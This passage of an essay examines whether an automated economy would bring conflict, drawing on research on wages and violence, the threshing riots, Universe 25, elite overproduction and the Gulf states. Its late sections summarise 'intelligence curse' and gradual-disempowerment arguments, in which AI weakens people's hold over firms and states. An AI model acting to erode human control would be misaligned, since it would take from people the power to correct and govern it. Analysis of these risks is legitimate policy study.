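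Surveys suggest that most workers would keep working even if they didn't need the money. In 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80 per cent of employed American men would go on working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably. When Gallup asked in 2013 about winning $10 million in a lottery, 68 per cent said they would keep working. People may overstate this to avoid sounding lazy, but Guido Imbens and colleagues found in 2001 that real lottery winners in Massachusetts cut their earnings by only about 11 cents for each dollar of prize money they received annually. All these people could imagine keeping a job that someone needed them to do, so this evidence doesn't show whether they would want one that a machine could do better.

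Governments might therefore consider preserving jobs for the benefits besides pay. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) recommend phasing work out gradually as machines produce more income and human work becomes less valuable, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Welfare rules that make people with low earning power work for their benefits do the opposite. With an unconditional basic income, people who enjoy the structure or companionship of work could still do it for little or no pay.

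That leaves two reasons for governments to encourage work. The first is that work can benefit other people, which economists call an externality. Suppose a shop assistant's work is worth £1 an hour to the shop, she values the company and routine at £4, and she values an hour of free time at £7. She will stop working, and nothing is wrong with that. But if her presence also helps neighbours to know one another, which is worth £3 an hour to them, her work is worth £8 in total, more than her free time, and a subsidy of a little over £2 an hour would make everyone better off. The second reason is what Korinek and Juelfs call an internality, a benefit to the worker that she fails to take into account. If the company and routine are really worth £7 an hour to her but she only notices this after several bad months at home, the subsidy would again be justified.

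They warn that people may find it hard to agree on these values. A government that thinks it knows what is good for the shop assistant could use the same reasoning to keep her in a job she hates. A preserved job may also do little for achievement. If she knows a machine could do it for less and the state pays her mainly to keep her busy, she has a routine and colleagues but contributes little of value. Korinek and Juelfs see more of a future for what they call nostalgic jobs, in which customers value having a human do the work.

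They conjecture that, in the long run, society would do better to find other ways of providing what work now provides. Study groups are an obvious candidate, and the £2 subsidy could pay for a room and a tutor instead. If a class brought neighbours together as well as the shop did, and the assistant enjoyed it more, it would be the better use of the money. Sweden's subsidised study circles show that this can work on a large scale, though people attend for an evening a week and the circles have never had to replace a job.

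## Whether abundance without work would bring conflict

Subsidised classes could replace the company people lose with their jobs, but only if society stays peaceful. People doubt that it would for different reasons. Some think that idle people turn violent. Others expect people to keep fighting over rank and whatever stays scarce. Others worry that the owners of the machines, who would no longer need anybody's work, might treat everyone else as expendable.

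### Wages and violence

The main economic theory of violence concerns pay rather than idleness, and goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Someone who joins a militia gives up the wage they could have earned, so fighting has an opportunity cost. Berman, Callen and colleagues applied this theory to insurgents in *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2009). Each potential fighter has a threshold wage above which he prefers to work, which depends on his beliefs, his fear of death and much else. If 100 men in a district have a threshold of $5 a day and another 200 have a threshold of $3, nobody fights when work pays $6, 100 fight when it pays $4, and 300 fight when it pays $2.

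Aid programmes that create jobs in war zones rest on this theory, and usually on the unstated assumptions that fighting is a full-time job, that it needs little skill and that armed groups are short of recruits. Berman and colleagues think all of these assumptions are questionable in some wars. For instance, a guerrilla may farm by day.

Colombia's civil war provides some of the best evidence for the theory. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used records of violence in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee needs many pickers. When its price collapsed between 1997 and 2003, largely because Brazil and Vietnam were growing more, wages and working hours fell in coffee areas. Those areas had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more deaths than other places. The direction of the effect is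 more certain than its size, since Dube and Vargas's 2008 draft put the increases at 4 to 8 per cent.

Oil had the opposite effect. Oil wells employ few people, so a higher price does little for wages but gives armed groups more to steal. As the price climbed between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14 per cent in municipalities that produced oil, and kidnappings of politicians and local leaders rose too.

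An automated economy would look more like the oil towns than the coffee towns, because it would produce a great deal with few workers. Dube and Vargas use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people turn from work to stealing until stealing pays no better. For example, 100 villagers might each be able to earn £1 a day, while the owners of the land and machines receive £100. If four villagers form a gang, the other 96 earn £96 and the village's total income is £196. If the gang steals 2 per cent of everything, each thief gets 98p. Each worker also keeps 98p after the theft, so nobody gains by switching.

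If better machines raise the owners' income to £400 and wages stay at £1, theft becomes more attractive because there is more to steal. Suppose a gang needs 25 members to steal 5 per cent of everyone's income. The gang will grow to 25, at which point each thief and each worker ends up with 95p.

In this model, a basic income helps only if thieves can lose it. If the village taxes the owners to give every villager £2 a day, and gang members keep theirs even if they steal, stealing is as tempting as before. If they lose it, the gang shrinks to about three. The model leaves out police, loyalty and hatred, so its numbers only illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to predict what would happen in a real village.

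### Evidence against the theory

Berman and colleagues found that places in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines had fewer attacks on government forces and their allies when unemployment was higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They matched surveys of unemployment to military records of attacks, including nearly 150,000 incidents in Iraq, and allowed for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected a whole country. The result is harder to dismiss because fighting destroys jobs, which by itself should make violence and unemployment rise together.

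They suggest two explanations. Security measures such as checkpoints and blast walls may reduce both violence and employment, because they keep out lorries as well as bombers. Poor people may also sell information about insurgents for less. The researchers' data could not distinguish between these explanations.

The Colombian study is the cleaner test of pay, because fighting in Colombia does not affect Brazil's coffee harvests, while American military action strongly affected unemployment in Baghdad. Later work mostly agrees with the Colombian study. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, pooled 46 natural experiments and found no effect of prices on average, but higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) examined 118 low- and middle-income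 countries between 1957 and 2007 and found that a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance that a civil war would start by about 30 per cent. The effect is no longer statistically significant if the price index lets each country's mix of exports change over time, though Ciccone gives good reasons for holding the mix fixed.

Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, report an experiment in Liberia that offered farm training and equipment to men at high risk of joining armed groups. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men were farming more, spending fewer hours on illegal work and showing less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. Those who had not received their equipment and were expecting cash later cut back most on illegal and mercenary work, which suggests that the prospect of losing a future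 payment helps keep men out of trouble. Training without equipment seems to have done little.

### When machines took the threshing

Threshing machines set off violence in the English countryside in 1830. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and many labourers had no other work until spring. In the "Captain Swing" riots, named after the imaginary leader who signed threatening letters, crowds burned barns and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents.

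In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with the machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and soil influenced how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, which suggests that the machines helped to cause the riots.

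Parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, had fewer riots. The machines caused more unrest where landowners had enclosed the commons, the shared land on which poor families had grazed animals and gathered fuel. The commons had given those families something to live on besides wages, a little like a basic income, so this is weak evidence that such an income calms people whom machines replace. But losing the commons had also angered them, and the data don't show whether anger or poverty caused the extra unrest.

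These rioters were poor and wanted their work back. Idleness without poverty is harder to study, but Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2003) offer a partial test, comparing crime by American teenagers on ordinary school days and on days when schools closed for teacher training. Teenagers committed 14 per cent less property crime when school was in session but 28 per cent more violent crime, probably because school brings together people who quarrel. Unemployed adults do not always become violent either, and those in Marienthal lost interest even in politics.

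### Universe 25

People who think abundance ruins societies often cite a colony of mice. In 1968, according to The Scientist, John B. Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a pen with plenty of nesting material and unlimited food and water. He called it Universe 25. The colony grew to 2,200 mice, then stopped breeding, and by 1972 all the mice were dead, according to The Disappearing Spoon, a history of science podcast. Calhoun wrote that something similar could happen to humans.

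But Calhoun's rodent experiments were about crowding. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008) explains that his animals had everything they needed except space. He believed that a rat or a person could cope with a group of about twelve, and that more contact than that led to aggression and withdrawal. In his earlier pens, males attacked females and young, mothers abandoned their litters, and the weaker animals huddled in the middle. The animals could not leave, whereas robots that build houses and grow food would not confine people to crowded spaces.

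Calhoun's experiment also cannot show that idleness caused the harm, because it had no comparison group of mice that worked for their food. Laboratory mice everywhere get food without working for it, and those with enough room keep breeding.

Crowding itself does not seem to affect people as it affected the mice. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman, inspired by Calhoun's work, put volunteers in crowded rooms in the 1970s and found no consistent harm. Calhoun did not believe that humanity was doomed, and he spent his later years trying to design pens in which rodents would cooperate at high density. Ramsden and Adams describe his frustration that hardly anyone paid attention to this work.

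### Too many graduates for too few positions

Robots could not supply more seats in government or other positional goods, and competition for them could turn nasty. Peter Turchin, a former population biologist who now looks for mathematical patterns in history, thinks such competition has repeatedly helped to break states. He calls the problem elite overproduction and compares it to musical chairs in which the number of players grows but the number of chairs does not. The losers are educated, ambitious and well connected, so they can organise people who have grievances of their own.

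Turchin's index of political stress multiplies popular misery, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state's finances, so a large number of frustrated graduates should matter little in a country where most people are content. In 2010 he warned in the journal Nature that instability in the United States and western Europe would peak around 2020, and he listed an "overproduction of young graduates with advanced degrees" among the signs.

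Riots and political violence did increase in the United States, and a mob stormed the Capitol in January 2021. But a forecast of more unrest within a decade can easily come true, and Turchin could not have foreseen the pandemic or the police killing of George Floyd, which contributed a lot to the unrest. Critics also object that he has only about two American cycles to work from and that his meaning of "elite" shifts between the rich and the educated. He points out that the number of American lawyers tripled between the mid-1970s and 2011, while the population grew by 45 per cent. Yet graduates' pay advantage grew for much of that time, which is odd if there were too few good positions for them.

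Better evidence comes from China, where for 1,300 years men studied the Confucian classics to pass the examinations for government office. The government abolished the examinations in 1905. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia (2016) compared 262 prefectures, each of which had a quota limiting how many candidates could pass. After 1905, men from prefectures with larger quotas per head were more likely to join revolutionary groups, and those prefectures had more uprisings in 1911, when the empire fell. The most likely reason is that more people there had spent years preparing for examinations that no longer existed.

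Gudrun Østby, Henrik Urdal and Kendra Dupuy (2019) reviewed the statistical studies and found that more education mostly goes with less political violence. The danger seems to come from promising people a position and then withdrawing it. A retired nurse who takes up Latin has no such promise to lose, but students now borrowing to train for office careers that AI may close do. Their situation is closer to that of the Chinese candidates, though they have more alternatives.

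Turchin's formula also gives a reason to worry about full automation. He measures popular misery partly by wages relative to output per person. If robots multiplied output while wages stood still, his misery index would rise even if everyone was comfortable. Whether people actually felt miserable would depend on whether they compared their lives with their grandparents' or with the robot owners', which is Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs.

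### When owners no longer need workers

Conflict might also be one-sided. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their citizens badly. A government that lives on oil instead of income tax can do without healthy, educated people who earn good wages, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to complaints. Drago and Laine think AI could put every government and large company in that position.

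Companies might cut staff from the bottom up, a process that Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement. They would stop hiring juniors, then replace middle managers, and continue towards the top. At each step, the remaining workers would have less bargaining power, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), an interview with Drago, also covers what might slow this down, such as knowledge that workers have never written down.

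Drago and Laine doubt that good laws alone would last, since a government could repeal them once it no longer needed the public. They want better democratic institutions and technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful for as long as possible. Drago co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, so he may have a commercial interest in such technology.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that companies, states and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas need people to make them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no machine seizes power and no owner means harm. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not. The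 successful firm then lobbies for rules that suit it, and a state that depends on its taxes gives way. On this account, owners could lose control too, since their involvement in decisions would also slow their companies down.

Rich economies hardly need pensioners' labour, yet governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, because pensioners vote and everyone else expects to grow old. Economic need has not reliably protected people either. Slave owners depended entirely on their slaves' work, and used violence to get it. Laws, votes and the ability to resist may protect people better than economic usefulness does.

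Drago and Laine could answer that pensions developed in states that needed the workers who paid for them, and that younger workers would still strike to protect them. No country has yet tested whether voting rights survive once nobody's work is needed. Much would also depend on whether AI systems worked for ordinary people. If everyone had a capable AI to read legislation, spot abuses and organise campaigns, citizens might watch their governments more closely than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because companies and states would have far more computing power.

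The resource curse is also less certain than the analogy suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the damage began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969. It still taxes its citizens heavily and saves most of the oil money in a public fund. If AI resembles oil, its effects depend heavily on the institutions a country already has when it arrives.

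### The Gulf states

The six Arab monarchies on the Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) are the closest existing example of a society in which others do the manual work. In Qatar and the Emirates, about one resident in ten is a citizen. Migrants, mostly from South Asia, do nearly all the building, cleaning and driving, and citizens share in the oil and gas income through free schooling and health care, cheap energy and housing grants.

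Citizens have not stopped working. Governments hand out much of the money as salaries, and in Kuwait about four in five citizens with jobs work for the state, often for short hours and with little risk of dismissal. Saudi Arabia has been pushing citizens towards private employers since oil prices fell in the mid-2010s. The share of Saudi women who work or are looking for work has roughly doubled since 2017, to about 35 per cent.

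Citizens do study, but women study much more than men. About seven in ten students at Qatar University are women, and women also clearly outnumber men at Kuwait University. Natasha Ridge explains the gap in *Education and the Reverse Gender Divide in the Gulf States* (2014). A young man can get a well-paid post in the army or police without a degree, while a woman usually needs one for the jobs open to her, such as teaching. Part of the gap arises because some men study abroad. Even so, men have more secure incomes and less to gain from a degree, and they study less, as the enrolment studies in other countries would suggest.

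Oil states have paid for more research than their own citizens have done. Saudi Arabia opened a lavishly funded science university, KAUST, in 2009 and now publishes many papers, but most of KAUST's professors come from abroad. In 2011 the journal Science reported that other Saudi universities were paying highly cited foreign scientists to list them as a second employer and work there for a few weeks a year. Kuwait, which has shared its oil income for longer than most oil states, spends a few tenths of 1 per cent of its GDP on research, compared with an average of about 2.7 per cent in OECD countries.

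Citizens have few political rights. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, classed all six as not free in its 2025 report. Kuwait had the strongest parliament until its emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Drago and Laine would predict these limits on rights, but not the spending on citizens. These governments need few of their citizens as workers or taxpayers, yet they have built schools, hospitals and universities for them.

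One reason Gulf rulers share oil wealth is fear of unrest. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for over a year, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. Bahrain has much less oil to share, and its Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population. It had mass protests, which the government crushed with the help of Saudi troops.

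The Gulf also provides little evidence that comfortable people with free time turn violent. Qatar and the Emirates have fewer than one homicide a year per 100,000 people, although strict policing and the threat of deporting migrants probably help keep the rate low.

The comparison with robots fails in several ways. Migrants are people whom employers can exploit and who have no share in the abundance they produce. They include engineers, doctors and professors as well as cleaners, so the Gulf partly resembles a fully automated society. But it buys what it lacks from countries where people still work, and a fully automated world would have no such countries. Gulf citizens know that the oil money may run out, which gives them a reason to study that people with permanent robots would not have. They are also a privileged minority who can look down on the people doing the work, a status that would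 disappear if machines did the work for everyone.

Above all, Gulf rulers still depend on people to keep them in power. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, as many did in Tunisia in January 2011, when the president fled after a month of protests. A ruler with robot police would not face that risk, and would have less need to buy his citizens' loyalty with free universities.
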